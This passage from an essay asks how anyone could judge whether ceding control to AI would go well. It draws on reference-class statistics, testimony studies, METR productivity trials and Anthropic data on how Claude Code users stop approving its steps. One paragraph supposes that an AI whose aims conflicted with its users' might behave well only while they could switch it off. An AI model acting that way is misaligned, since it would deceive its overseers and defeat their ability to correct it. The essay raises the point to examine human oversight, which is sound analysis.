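so she should apply. She hasn't ruled out either possibility, but she has given weight to both. Her answer changes if she puts the chance of the better distribution below about 22%.

Moss could reply that such probabilities are justified but still aren't knowledge, since the applicant may have overlooked some trait that matters. Pettigrew answers that this standard is too high. Nobody knows all the causes that affect whether it will rain in the next ten minutes, so by this standard, on a day when a lot depended on it, nobody could know that rain was at least 50% likely. He also doesn't think that knowledge is always the ideal. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella may be better off with a justified belief that rain is at least 90% likely than with knowledge that it is at least 50% likely.

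I think Pettigrew has the better argument here, and that a parent-to-be would agree, because she has evidence about what makes parenthood go well or badly, and her 25% estimate is based on it. Without such evidence, Pettigrew's method still produces a number, but that number is no more reliable than the guess used to produce it.

### What happens with no cases

Bayesian updating is the standard way to revise probabilities given new evidence. A person starts with a prior for each hypothesis, which is how likely she thinks it is before seeing the evidence. She multiplies each prior by how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If there is no evidence, her priors stay the same.

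Suppose she wants to estimate the chance that a society that cedes control to AI would be better off for it. She has no idea, so she treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which is called a uniform prior. If *n* societies had already done it and *s* of them were better off, her estimate for the next would be

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

With no cases, the formula gives 1/2. One good case would give 2/3, and nine good cases out of ten would give 10/12, or about 0.83.

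That 1/2 comes entirely from the prior. If she had sorted the outcomes into better, worse and much the same, and given each the same probability, she would have started at 1/3 and stayed there. An enthusiast who starts at 0.9 and a sceptic who starts at 0.1 also stay where they are. Evidence would ordinarily bring them closer together, but the first direct evidence would arrive only after some society had ceded control, when it could help other societies but not that one.

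The natural response to an empty class is to widen it until it has members. If the ruler doesn't have to be an AI, the class includes people who lived under human rulers they couldn't remove. If the authority doesn't have to be irrevocable, it includes people whose benefits or loans depend on software, and perhaps even people who have let a chatbot plan their week. These classes keep different features of the original, and no statistical rule determines which feature is safe to drop.

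### Borrowing at a discount

Statisticians often want to use data from similar but not identical cases, such as results from an earlier drug trial with slightly different patients. Ignoring the earlier results would be wasteful, but treating those patients as though they were in the new trial might be misleading. *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models* (Ibrahim and Chen, 2000) proposed a compromise called the power prior, which raises the likelihood of the old data to a power *a* between 0 and 1 before combining it with the initial prior. An old case counts as much as a new one at *a* = 1, ten old cases count as one new one at *a* = 0.1, and the old data have no effect at *a* = 0.

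Suppose there are 20 reports from people in a situation somewhat like living under AI authority, and 16 are favourable. With a uniform prior, the estimated chance of a favourable outcome is

(1 + 16*a*) / (2 + 20*a*)

The table gives the result for several weights. The standard deviation measures how much uncertainty about that chance remains.

| Weight on the analogous reports | They count as | Estimate | Standard deviation |
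|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 reports | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 10 reports | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 2 reports | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| 0 | No reports | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Whether the weight given to the reports affects the decision depends on the stakes. If a bad outcome would be twice as bad as a good one would be good, ceding control is worth it only when the chance of a good outcome is above 2/3. The chance is above 2/3 if the reports get full weight, but not if they get one-tenth weight. If a bad outcome would be nine times as bad, the chance has to be above 0.9, which it isn't at any weight.

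In a drug trial, statisticians can use the data to help decide how much weight to give results from earlier patients. If the new patients' results don't resemble the earlier ones, they can discount the earlier ones more heavily. When the class is empty, there are no new results to compare. The 20 reports would look the same whether the situation they come from is a close match for AI rule or a very poor one, so someone has to judge how similar the two are and defend that judgement on other grounds.

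Discounting reduces the influence of the analogous reports but doesn't correct any bias in them, so the bias has to be corrected first. Suppose 16 of the 20 people said they were content, but only 10 really were and the other 6 were afraid to complain. The corrected estimate is 0.50 at every weight, whereas discounting the uncorrected reports to one-tenth still gives 0.65.

A fixed discount can also fail when there are many reports. If 20,000 chatbot users answered a survey and 16,000 were favourable, a one-tenth weight would still leave the equivalent of 2,000 reports. The estimate would be 0.80, with almost no remaining uncertainty. But surveying more users doesn't make using a chatbot any more like being governed by an AI. A sensible analyst would therefore cap how much any one class can contribute, however many people are in it, and would learn more from a second, different class than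 from another 20,000 users.

### Reference class forecasting

Predicting from reference classes is a well-known method with a good record in some fields. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) illustrates it with a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum on decision-making. A year into the work, the members guessed that they would need another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman asked one member, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had done. He said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team finished eight years later.

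Kahneman and Lovallo say the team first took the inside view, predicting from the details of the plan, and the expert then took the outside view, predicting from how similar cases turned out. He had known the relevant facts all along but hadn't thought to use them in his own first estimate.

Experiments on everyday tasks have found much the same thing. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (2002) asked some people to describe their Christmas shopping plans in detail, and this group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group, asked only for a date, expected to finish about four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average, so describing their plans in detail had made people's predictions worse.

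The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure for large building projects. A forecaster finds comparable past projects, works out how far their costs overran, and decides where in that distribution the new project belongs. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had found that rail projects overran their budgets by about 45% on average and roads by about 20%. An early use of the procedure was for a planned Edinburgh tram line, which its promoters estimated would cost £320 million, including contingency. Under the procedure, the line needed a budget of £400 million to have an 80% chance of staying within it. The tram that opened in 2014 cost £776 million, though that figure includes parts of a second line, so the comparison isn't exact. The forecast based on past projects was closer than the promoters' estimate, but apparently still much too low.

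Some evidence also comes from political forecasting. In tournaments organised by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, volunteers who had less than an hour of training were roughly 6 to 11% more accurate than those who had none. The training covered other techniques besides how to look for comparison classes, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to comparison classes.

All of this assumes that the new case belongs to a known group. That is reasonable for a tram line, since the same sorts of contractors and politicians build most of them and the costs are all in money. A forecaster can also adjust for a weak team, as the curriculum expert did. Nobody can make such an adjustment for ceding control, because there is no distribution of past cases to place it in.

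### The dispute over classes for advanced AI

People who forecast the effects of advanced AI have argued for years about which reference class to use. Those who expect little trouble might use earlier technologies that caused panics and turned out fine as the reference class, while those who are worried might use what happened to other species when humans arrived.

In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) argues that people should stop using the term. His post opens with someone telling him that the outside view is the only way to understand an AGI takeoff, meaning a rapid rise of AI to and beyond human ability, because no one has ever seen one. Kokotajlo replies that this is exactly backwards, because the outside view would be far more useful if there had been many takeoffs to learn from.

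Kokotajlo was once enthusiastic about the outside view after reading Tetlock's work, but he came to think that people were using the term for too many things. His list includes reference class forecasting proper, extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, and distrusting a claim because it sounds weird. Evidence that one of these works isn't evidence that the others do, so he wants people to say which they mean.

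A commenter on the post went further, arguing that good forecasters might extend a straight twenty-year trend by five years, but they don't pick five historical events that ended the same way and predict that a sixth will too. Kokotajlo agreed and added analogy to his list, saying that much so-called reference class forecasting is just analogy, and often poor analogy. Other critics said that advanced AI often differs more from the members of its supposed class than they differ from each other, and that people use the class to shut down discussion of how AI might differ.

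Some people wanted to keep the term "outside view." One reader thought it picks out something real that is broader than reference class forecasting, and that people should be asked to be more specific. Kokotajlo understood another critic to be arguing that most of the items on his list are forms of statistical reasoning, which is what Tetlock studied, so it makes sense to group them.

Both sides of the dispute over the word accept that a frequency from dissimilar cases deserves little trust, and that agreement matters more for ceding control than the dispute does. Evidence from foreign governors or automated benefit systems is evidence by analogy. It can be good evidence, but only to the extent that the causes of the outcomes in those cases would also operate under AI rule.

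### Questions to ask of any substitute

The features most likely to matter are those that would change how people fared or what they reported. One is the kind of authority involved, since people can ignore an adviser but are bound by an official's decision, even if both give the same answers. Another is the range of decisions the authority makes. Someone who loses an appeal over a parking fine can still go to a court, a newspaper or her representative. If the same system ran all of these, losing the appeal would be a different experience, and we couldn't learn how from studies of parking fines.

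It also matters whether people could end the arrangement in practice as well as on paper. People who can vote for a change may put up with a bad year more easily, or they may complain more because complaining could work. A governor whom the public can dismiss has a reason to behave well, so his record may not predict what he would do once they couldn't dismiss him. Similarly, an AI system whose aims conflicted with those of its users might behave well only while they could switch it off. Even a long and excellent record under human oversight would therefore not show how the system would act without that oversight.

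A substitute reference class may also have the wrong kind of ruler. Human rulers get tired, take bribes, favour their relatives and eventually die. An AI system would have no relatives to favour, so the history of human misrule might make AI rule look worse than it would be. It could also make AI rule look too safe, because human rulers depend on soldiers and clerks who can refuse an order, and an AI system might not need them. AI systems also differ from one another, so people's experience of a simple program that scores loan applications may be poor evidence about a system able to run a government.

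Finally, the witnesses have to be comparable. The conditions from the previous section apply here, but groups pose an additional problem because some members never get to report. Emigrants, prisoners and the dead rarely appear in surveys of how a population likes its government. A sample of satisfied users likewise leaves out everyone who tried the product and stopped.

A single mismatch can make a substitute nearly useless, so it would be a mistake to score it on each question and average the scores. For example, a case that matches perfectly except that people could leave whenever they liked may be little help in predicting life in a society they couldn't leave. Sometimes, though, a mismatch makes evidence stronger in one direction. If people suffer badly under automated decisions that they can appeal, removing the appeal is unlikely to help them, whatever exact weight we give the mismatch.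 But if they are content, that may be because they can appeal.

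## How well reports from changed people predict: experiments and surveys

The testimony reply works only if one person's report of an experience helps another person predict how she will find it, which psychologists can test. The strongest support comes from experiments on small experiences that don't change people. There is less evidence on larger changes, which may have altered the witnesses' standards as well as their circumstances.

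### One stranger's rating against one's own imagination

In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (*Science*, 2009), the psychologists Daniel Gilbert, Matthew Killingsworth, Rebecca Eyre and Timothy Wilson asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a speed date with a particular man. According to Time magazine, the women were 33 undergraduates and each date lasted five minutes. Some of the women saw the man's photograph and read his profile. The others learned only how much another woman, whom they had never met, had enjoyed her date with him.

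The women who had only the rating predicted their own enjoyment much more accurately, according to Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009). In the *Science* paper, their average error was roughly half that of the women who had seen the profile. In a second experiment, people predicted how they would feel when they received negative comments about their personality from a peer. Some read the comments in advance, while others learned only how a stranger had felt on receiving them. Those who knew only the stranger's reaction predicted better.

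Most participants did not expect this. Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, report that 75% of respondents thought the information about the man would be the better guide. Even after their dates, both groups of women said they would want the profile and photograph next time. Gilbert attributes this to people overestimating how much they differ from one another. He told the Harvard Gazette that an alien who knew everything one human being liked and disliked would know a great deal about the whole species.

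A report can also include what a description leaves out. Walsh and Ayton describe an earlier experiment by Norwick, Gilbert and Wilson, in which people received a prize and then had to do a tedious task. Newcomers who knew only how an earlier participant had felt predicted their own feelings accurately, while those who knew what the prize was predicted badly, arguably because they pictured the prize and forgot about the boredom. A claimant's report that an automated benefits system wore her down may be useful in the same way, because a description of the software wouldn't mention that effect.

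The speed-dating experiment tested testimony under nearly ideal conditions. The earlier dater had met the same man in the same setting, had little reason to lie, and presumably had the same tastes afterward. The experiment did not test reports from people whose preferences had changed. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) adds that relying on someone else's experience works poorly when people's emotional responses vary widely, though it calls such cases rare. Paul thinks parenthood is one of them. Living under a particular kind of government may be another, since people who share a government often disagree sharply about how good it is.

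### People discount other people's reports

Outside a laboratory, people who hear how someone felt about an experience usually also hear what the experience was. Walsh and Ayton studied how people use both kinds of information. They asked 639 people, nearly all of them students, to imagine that a doctor had just diagnosed them with a chronic illness and to predict, on a scale from 1 to 9, how happy they would be a year later. They excluded anyone who had kidney disease or was close to someone who did, which left 591 responses.

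One group read a description of kidney failure and dialysis, which would take about four hours in hospital three days a week or an hour a day at home. Another group learned only that ten people who had lived with the condition for at least a year rated their happiness at 6.5 on average. A third group got both. The people who had only the rating predicted the most happiness for themselves, though still less than 6.5. Those who had only the description predicted the least, and the third group fell in between.

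In later experiments Walsh and Ayton changed the size of the sample, and people discounted it just as much. So they seem to have discounted it because they thought they would react differently from the patients, rather than because ten patients is a small sample.

Walsh and Ayton call the discounting inappropriate. Since none of their respondents fell ill, though, they had to assume, without being able to test it, that the patients' 6.5 was the right answer. If the patients' testimony is accurate, the experiment is good evidence that people make too little use of testimony. But a respondent might reasonably have wondered whether someone on dialysis means the same thing by 6.5 as a healthy student does.

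### Forecasts of transformative outcomes

Paul says that people can't imagine a transformative outcome because it is a new kind of experience. If so, they should be worse at predicting how they will feel after transformative events than after familiar ones. To check this, Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, started from 84 studies in an earlier meta-analysis of affective forecasting, the prediction of one's own future feelings. They classed each event as transformative in Paul's sense, such as a serious disease, or as familiar, such as a football game. Many studies didn't suit the comparison, often because they asked about a particular emotion instead of happiness. That left 44 studies of familiar events, with 4,104 participants, and four studies of transformative events, with 926.

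In a typical study of this kind, some people predict how happy they will be after an event, and people who have been through it report how happy they are. Mathony and Messerli measured the gap between the two in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. The average gap was 0.697 for familiar events, such as football results, and 0.706 for transformative ones, so people predicted both about equally badly. The difference was far smaller than 0.24, the smallest effect Mathony and Messerli thought worth caring about, so they concluded that the two gaps were equivalent and that Paul's main argument fails.

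On a poster about the same work, Mathony and Messerli suggest two reasons for this. The same biases may distort both kinds of forecast, and remembering a familiar experience may not help much because the memory is inaccurate too.

Four studies are not many, and the statistical test makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The result has 2,367 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information behind it. Counting each study once would have given at most 46, so the test must have counted individual participants. But participants in the same study were usually predicting much the same event, so the data from the 926 people cover only a handful of transformative events. A few more events could change the average a great deal.

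Sorting studies by event alone is also open to question, because it doesn't show which participants were changed. Randell (2023), in *Familiar transformative experiences*, argues that even a familiar kind of experience can transform someone because of facts about her outlook and circumstances. She also describes Andrew, an emergency doctor who becomes a patient in his own department. Nothing about the treatment surprises him, but it gives him a deeper understanding of patients and a new appreciation of his colleagues.

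Researchers also dispute how much of the gap is real. In many of the studies, people appear to have predicted how they would feel about the event and then reported how they felt in general, which makes them look worse at forecasting than they are. Mathony and Messerli reply that they only need to compare the two groups. That works if the mismatch inflated both averages equally, but it is hard to be confident that it did when one group has only four studies.

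The size of the gap may also be the wrong measure. *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* distinguishes absolute accuracy (how close a forecast is to the later feeling) from relative accuracy (whether higher forecasts go with better feelings). Suppose a woman predicts she would feel 80 out of 100 in one job and 60 in another, but would actually feel 60 and 40. Both forecasts are off by 20 points, yet she still picks the better job. Mathony and Messerli's result concerns absolute accuracy, so it does not show whether people facing a transformative choice can at least tell which option is better.

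Mathony and Messerli concede that they don't know how the participants made their forecasts. Some may have imagined the outcome, as Paul describes, while others may have relied on what they had heard from people who had been through it. If many did the latter, the result is weak evidence about imagination. Taken at face value, it weakens Paul's claim that transformative choices are special. It also gives people a reason to consult others about familiar choices, since their own imagination isn't reliable for those either. But it doesn't show that a changed person's report would help a prospective parent as a stranger's rating helped the speed daters.

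### People who went looking for a transformation

*A Transformative Trip?* (Neitzke-Spruill, Beit and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a study of Paul's chooser after the experience. The researchers interviewed 26 people who had attended retreats to take psychedelic drugs, mainly ayahuasca and psilocybin. Twenty described learning something they apparently could not have learned any other way. One said that if friends had told her she was loved, she would have shrugged it off, but under the drug she felt it. Twenty-five of the 26, including all twenty who had learned something new, reported some change in their identity, values, beliefs, desires or behaviour.

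Twenty-one of the 26 also said they'd had enough information to make an informed decision. They got it from scientific papers, podcasts, documentaries, retreat organisers and other people's accounts on YouTube. On the face of it, this is what defenders of testimony would predict for people who asked around before a transformative choice.

But people can feel well informed when they aren't. One woman had two very bad nights on a three-day ayahuasca retreat, both after drinking a second cup. She said she drank it partly because the leader pressed her to go deeper and partly because people she had listened to on podcasts and in videos had insisted on it. She came home less anxious but, by her own account, more cold-hearted, and she still said her research had prepared her. Another woman also felt very well informed, but she returned to her normal routine and wasn't transformed at all.

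The sample is also slanted. Neitzke-Spruill and colleagues found nine participants through personal contacts and the other seventeen through flyers that retreat organisations passed on. Most had gone for personal development, so they were already hoping for a change. Half had attended more than one retreat, which someone who hated the first is unlikely to do. Nobody interviewed them beforehand, so the only evidence of what they were like before is their own memory.

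### Disabled people's reports and two ways to read them

Few people choose to become disabled, so disabled people's reports mostly avoid that kind of selection. In *The Disability Paradox* (1999), the sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% rated their quality of life as good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger called this a paradox because most outsiders would have expected their quality of life to be far worse.

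One reading is that the outsiders are mistaken. Walsh and Ayton describe two possible causes. People asked to imagine an illness may think only about the illness and forget the rest of life, such as friends, meals and television. They may also picture the terrible first week and fail to foresee that they would get used to the illness. Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson (2005) tested exercises aimed at each mistake. Exercises that broadened people's focus had little effect, but those that got people to think about adapting reduced the bias. This result supports the reading that outsiders are mistaken, since they moved closer to the patients' view after thinking harder about living with the condition.

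Records of people's moods also support it. Riis and colleagues (2005) had dialysis patients and healthy people report their mood at random moments over a week. The two groups' moods were much alike, although healthy people had expected dialysis to make them much less happy. Participants didn't have to judge their lives as a whole, which is where lowered expectations would have the most effect.

The other reading is that the people reporting have changed. A patient who answers 6.5 may mean that things are going well considering her condition, or she may have stopped caring about things she can no longer do. A study of kidney patients by Smith and colleagues (2008) shows how hard it is to rule this out. Patients who had lived both on dialysis and with a transplant remembered their quality of life before the transplant as worse than they had rated it at the time. They may have made the best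 of dialysis while they were on it, or relief at having a new kidney may have made them remember dialysis as worse than it was.

However, *Affective forecasting* (Coleman 2022) reviews evidence that some conditions are much harder to get used to than others, and that outsiders underestimate how bad the harder ones are. Mental illness and chronic pain are the most likely examples. If disabled people said they were content only because they were making the best of things, those with chronic pain should sound as content as the rest. They sound less content, which is a reason to take the others' contentment seriously.

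### Adaptive preferences

The idea that people come to want whatever they can get has a long history in political philosophy. Its best-known modern treatment is Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster was concerned with preferences that shrink to fit a person's options without her noticing. He was much less troubled by people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have. If a government asks only whether people have what they want, it can count people whose preferences have shrunk as satisfied without giving them what they first wanted.

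Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to women's lives in *Women and Human Development* (2000). One of her examples is Jayamma, who spent years carrying bricks at a kiln in Kerala. Only men there could move up to better-paid work, but Jayamma accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum concludes that satisfaction can't be the final test of whether someone's life is going well. She proposes asking what people are actually able to do and be, using a list that includes bodily safety, education and a say in political decisions.

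By that standard, a population that ceded control to AI would have lost something important however happy it was afterwards, because it would no longer have an effective say. This conclusion doesn't depend on testimony. Someone who values political participation only for its results could disagree, and would then have to rely on evidence about how people fared.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader argues that outsiders often mistake a choice among bad options for a distorted preference. A woman who defers to her husband's family may know exactly what she gives up and have decided that deferring is the best way to keep her children housed. Her deference then reflects her options, which she might describe accurately. Khader reserves the term "adaptive preference" for preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that she formed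 in bad conditions, and that she would probably give up in better ones. Even then, Khader wants outsiders to work out with the person what should change.

Khader's caution matters for disability because a critic who dismisses a disabled person's contentment as adaptation has to assume that her condition is bad for her, which is the question her testimony was supposed to help answer. The caution also suggests improving people's conditions and checking whether they still want what they wanted before. That check would never be possible under an arrangement nobody can reverse.

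### What political systems do to preferences

Governments, unlike kidney disease, can teach people what to want from life, through schools, newspapers and the conduct they reward. Economists were able to measure this because the division of Germany put people with a shared history under two very different systems for more than forty years, and most of them had no say in which one.

In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln used a German household survey that asked, in 1997 and 2002, who should be responsible for people's financial security when they are out of work, ill or old. Answers ranged from only the state to only private forces. East Germans favoured the state more than West Germans did, even after allowing for differences in their economic circumstances. The gap was wider in older age groups, where the East Germans had lived under communism for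 longer. It narrowed between 1997 and 2002, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would take one to two generations to close.

The division was not a perfect experiment, because millions of people left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who most disliked state control may have been especially likely to go. That could account for some of the gap, but it doesn't easily explain why the people who stayed moved closer to western views after reunification. The survey also asked about the role of the state in general, so a respondent could favor government-funded care for pensioners without wanting the secret police back.

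*On the Endogeneity of Political Preferences* (2015), a larger study by Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln and Matthias Schündeln, examined support for democracy itself, using about 380,000 survey responses from 104 countries between 1994 and 2013. It compared people in the same country and year who had spent different lengths of time under democracy. Within one country those people also differ in age, but countries became democratic at different times, which helps separate the effect of living under democracy from that of growing older. People with more experience of democracy supported it more. About 8.5 extra years of democracy had as large an effect as the difference between a primary and a secondary education.

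This has two possible explanations, like the contentment of disabled people. People may learn from experience that democracy works, in which case those who have lived under it longest give the best-informed reports. Or they may grow fond of whatever system they live under, in which case a long-lived dictatorship would gain support in the same way. The study measured time under democracy, so it can't distinguish between them. East Germans' support for a large state outlasted the system that formed it, which suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

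It matters when researchers ask. People who have just come under a new system may dislike it because the transition was painful, while people who have lived under it for thirty years may approve partly because they have lived under it for so long.

### Which witnesses deserve the most weight

The most useful witnesses have lived under both arrangements, didn't choose the new one, and can criticise it without fear. East Germans who were adults before reunification come close. They knew both systems, few had chosen the first, and by 1997 they could speak freely to interviewers. People who attend psychedelic retreats also know life before and after the change, but they volunteered for it, as most heavy users of AI have. The parents Harman discusses present a further problem, because their gladness may express love for their children more than a judgement about parenthood.

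Researchers can design studies to avoid some of these faults. Random assignment removes self-selection. Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) studied students whose university had assigned them to houses at random, and found that the students had expected their house to affect their happiness far more than it did. The kidney patients' answers show why it helps to ask the same people before and after a change instead of relying on their memories.

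No study design removes the effect of changed standards, because people can judge only by their present preferences. But a woman who has come to admire the system that governs her can still say how long her appeal took, whether a human read it, and what happened to a neighbour who protested. These answers depend less on her preferences, so they are usually more reliable than her overall rating, provided she is free to give them. Complaints also deserve more weight than praise when the witness grew up under the system, since a system that shapes people's preferences would normally do so in its own favour.

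## What heavy users of AI report, and what their records show

People who already hand large parts of their work or private lives to AI are the closest available witnesses to what ceding control would be like. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its tool that writes and runs software on a user's instructions, spend an average of 20 hours a week on it. Other people ask a chatbot what to text a partner or whether to leave a job. None of them has ceded control, because the AI only advises them or carries out tasks they have set, and they can stop using it.

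These users have one big advantage as witnesses, which is that researchers can often compare what they say with a record of what happened.

### What developers believed about their speed

The best-known comparison comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their large public projects for about five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, mostly bug fixes and new features, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. When allowed to use AI, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude models from early 2025.

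| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut the time to about 80 minutes.

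The slowdown found in the trial is now out of date, because the tools have improved a great deal since. The trial was also small, with a margin of error running from 2% to 39% longer, and the developers knew their own code so well that AI could help them less than it would help a newcomer. But their mistake still matters for testimony, because they had just done the work both ways and couldn't tell which was faster. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, said in an interview for Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the trial doesn't fully explain why.

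The measured slowdown comes from developers' own reports of how long they spent on each task, so it doesn't show that they are unreliable about plain facts. They went wrong in comparing that time with how long the work would have taken without AI, which is the comparison that someone deciding whether to adopt AI needs. It may be better to ask users what happened and let researchers make the comparison, using a second group that worked without AI.

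### The developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and soon had trouble recruiting developers for it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report on 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both results are consistent with AI having made no difference.

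Becker and colleagues warn against relying on either figure, because a growing share of developers declined to take part. Participants had to do about half their tasks without AI, and many developers didn't want to, even though they could choose the tasks and would be paid $50 an hour. The first trial had paid $150 an hour, so the lower pay probably deterred some people too. Among the developers surveyed, 30% to 50% said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

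One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. Leaving out such tasks can greatly distort a trial's result. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take an hour each with or without AI, and two like the ones avoided. All ten would take her 48 hours by hand and 12 hours with AI, a saving of 75%. If she submits only the eight ordinary tasks, the trial will show no time saved.

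Becker and colleagues think that the missing developers and tasks are a minority, which limits the distortion, and that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026. They treat their estimate as a likely lower bound. However, the developer in the example might never have done the two long tasks by hand. In that case, AI let her do work she would otherwise have skipped, possibly because it wasn't worth much, rather than saving her 36 hours.

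Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers to try to separate how much faster AI made their tasks from how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was that AI made tasks three times faster. For value, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. The two gains can differ because, for example, a researcher may save a week by using AI to build an interactive dashboard that hardly matters to her project.

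The trial was short of AI's keenest users. The survey probably has the opposite selection problem, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and someone who tried AI tools and gave up on them has little reason to fill in a long questionnaire.

METR also had some reason to think respondents were exaggerating. Seven people gave at least two answers claiming that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could look at the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR leans slightly towards thinking this knowledge made them more accurate, but says they may have overcorrected.

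People may exaggerate their productivity gains because they see the code appear but don't see how little of it is released. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes research from MIT and the Wharton School on more than 100,000 developers. AI agents that work alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741%, but software releases rose by only 20%. Someone who produces eight times as much code will feel more productive, even if most of it is still waiting for review.

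METR's newest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided the refusals by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Claude models and gave them all eight hours to make a program run faster. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot, and METR presents it as an unpolished note. The design can show that one model is more useful than another, but not how people would have done without either.

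People can compare two ways of living only while they still have some experience of both, which makes it harder to learn from these witnesses. AI users have been able to stop using AI at any time, yet within about a year some of them were hard to persuade to do so, even for pay.

### Dependence and loss of skill

People who refuse to work without AI aren't necessarily dependent on it in a worrying way. One developer in METR's second trial compared doing too much work the old way to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Someone used to Uber can still walk. Most people would also turn down a modest payment to give up their washing machine, and few people would call that a loss of control.

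METR asked survey respondents how much pay they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. METR calls this weak evidence. It had Claude estimate salaries from each respondent's employer and location, and some respondents offered more than their entire estimated wage. The question was also hypothetical, so nobody had to give up pay or tools.

METR suggests repeating the question with a real chance that respondents lose access for a month. The experiment would also provide testimony that all this research lacks, from people who stopped delegating without choosing to. People who give up AI by choice are probably the ones it suited least, so we could learn little from their reports about how others would cope. Withdrawing access at random would avoid that problem, and researchers could measure what people could still do as well as how they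 felt about losing access.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. Four centres in Poland introduced this software at the end of 2021 but still did some colonoscopies without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) compared the colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those they did without it in the three months after.

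Before the software arrived, the 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without it, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). If the drop reflects lost skill, a few months of using AI some of the time left them noticeably worse at working alone.

But the study was observational, and it compared different patients in the two periods. The centres also did more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 compared with 795, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period, a lower rate than they had without it in the first. Software that highlights adenomas shouldn't make them harder to find, so some of the drop probably has another cause. A stronger study would randomly give some doctors the software and then test all of them without it.

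The doctors' own testimony would probably not have revealed a decline, because a patient whose adenoma was missed looks to the doctor like a patient who never had one. Developers have a better chance of noticing a decline in their skills, because broken code eventually fails. In Anthropic's study of how its own engineers and researchers use Claude, which surveyed 132 of them, some staff said they were worried about losing the skills they need to check its work.

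### How supervision changes with practice

Delegating to an AI becomes ceding control when people stop checking its work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, which at the time asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By the 750th session, the figure was over 40%.

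Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often than new users did, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5%. A turn is one stretch of work before Claude stops. Anthropic concludes that people who stop approving every step are still watching, and intervene when something needs correcting.

This conclusion is uncertain for two reasons. First, people who have used a tool 750 times mostly liked it enough to keep going, so trusting users may have stayed while wary ones left, and the comparison doesn't show that any particular person became more trusting. Second, most interruptions seem to have had little to do with preventing harm. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing information or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Interrupting an assistant that has misunderstood an instruction is much easier than noticing that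 it is about to do damage.

The longest stretches of unsupervised work are also getting longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds.

Anthropic later stopped making step-by-step approval the default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* defends the change partly on the grounds that users approve 97% of permission requests, which suggests that approving has become a habit. The figure doesn't prove this, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if the other 3% were harmful. To know whether users are paying attention, we would need to know how often they approve harmful requests.

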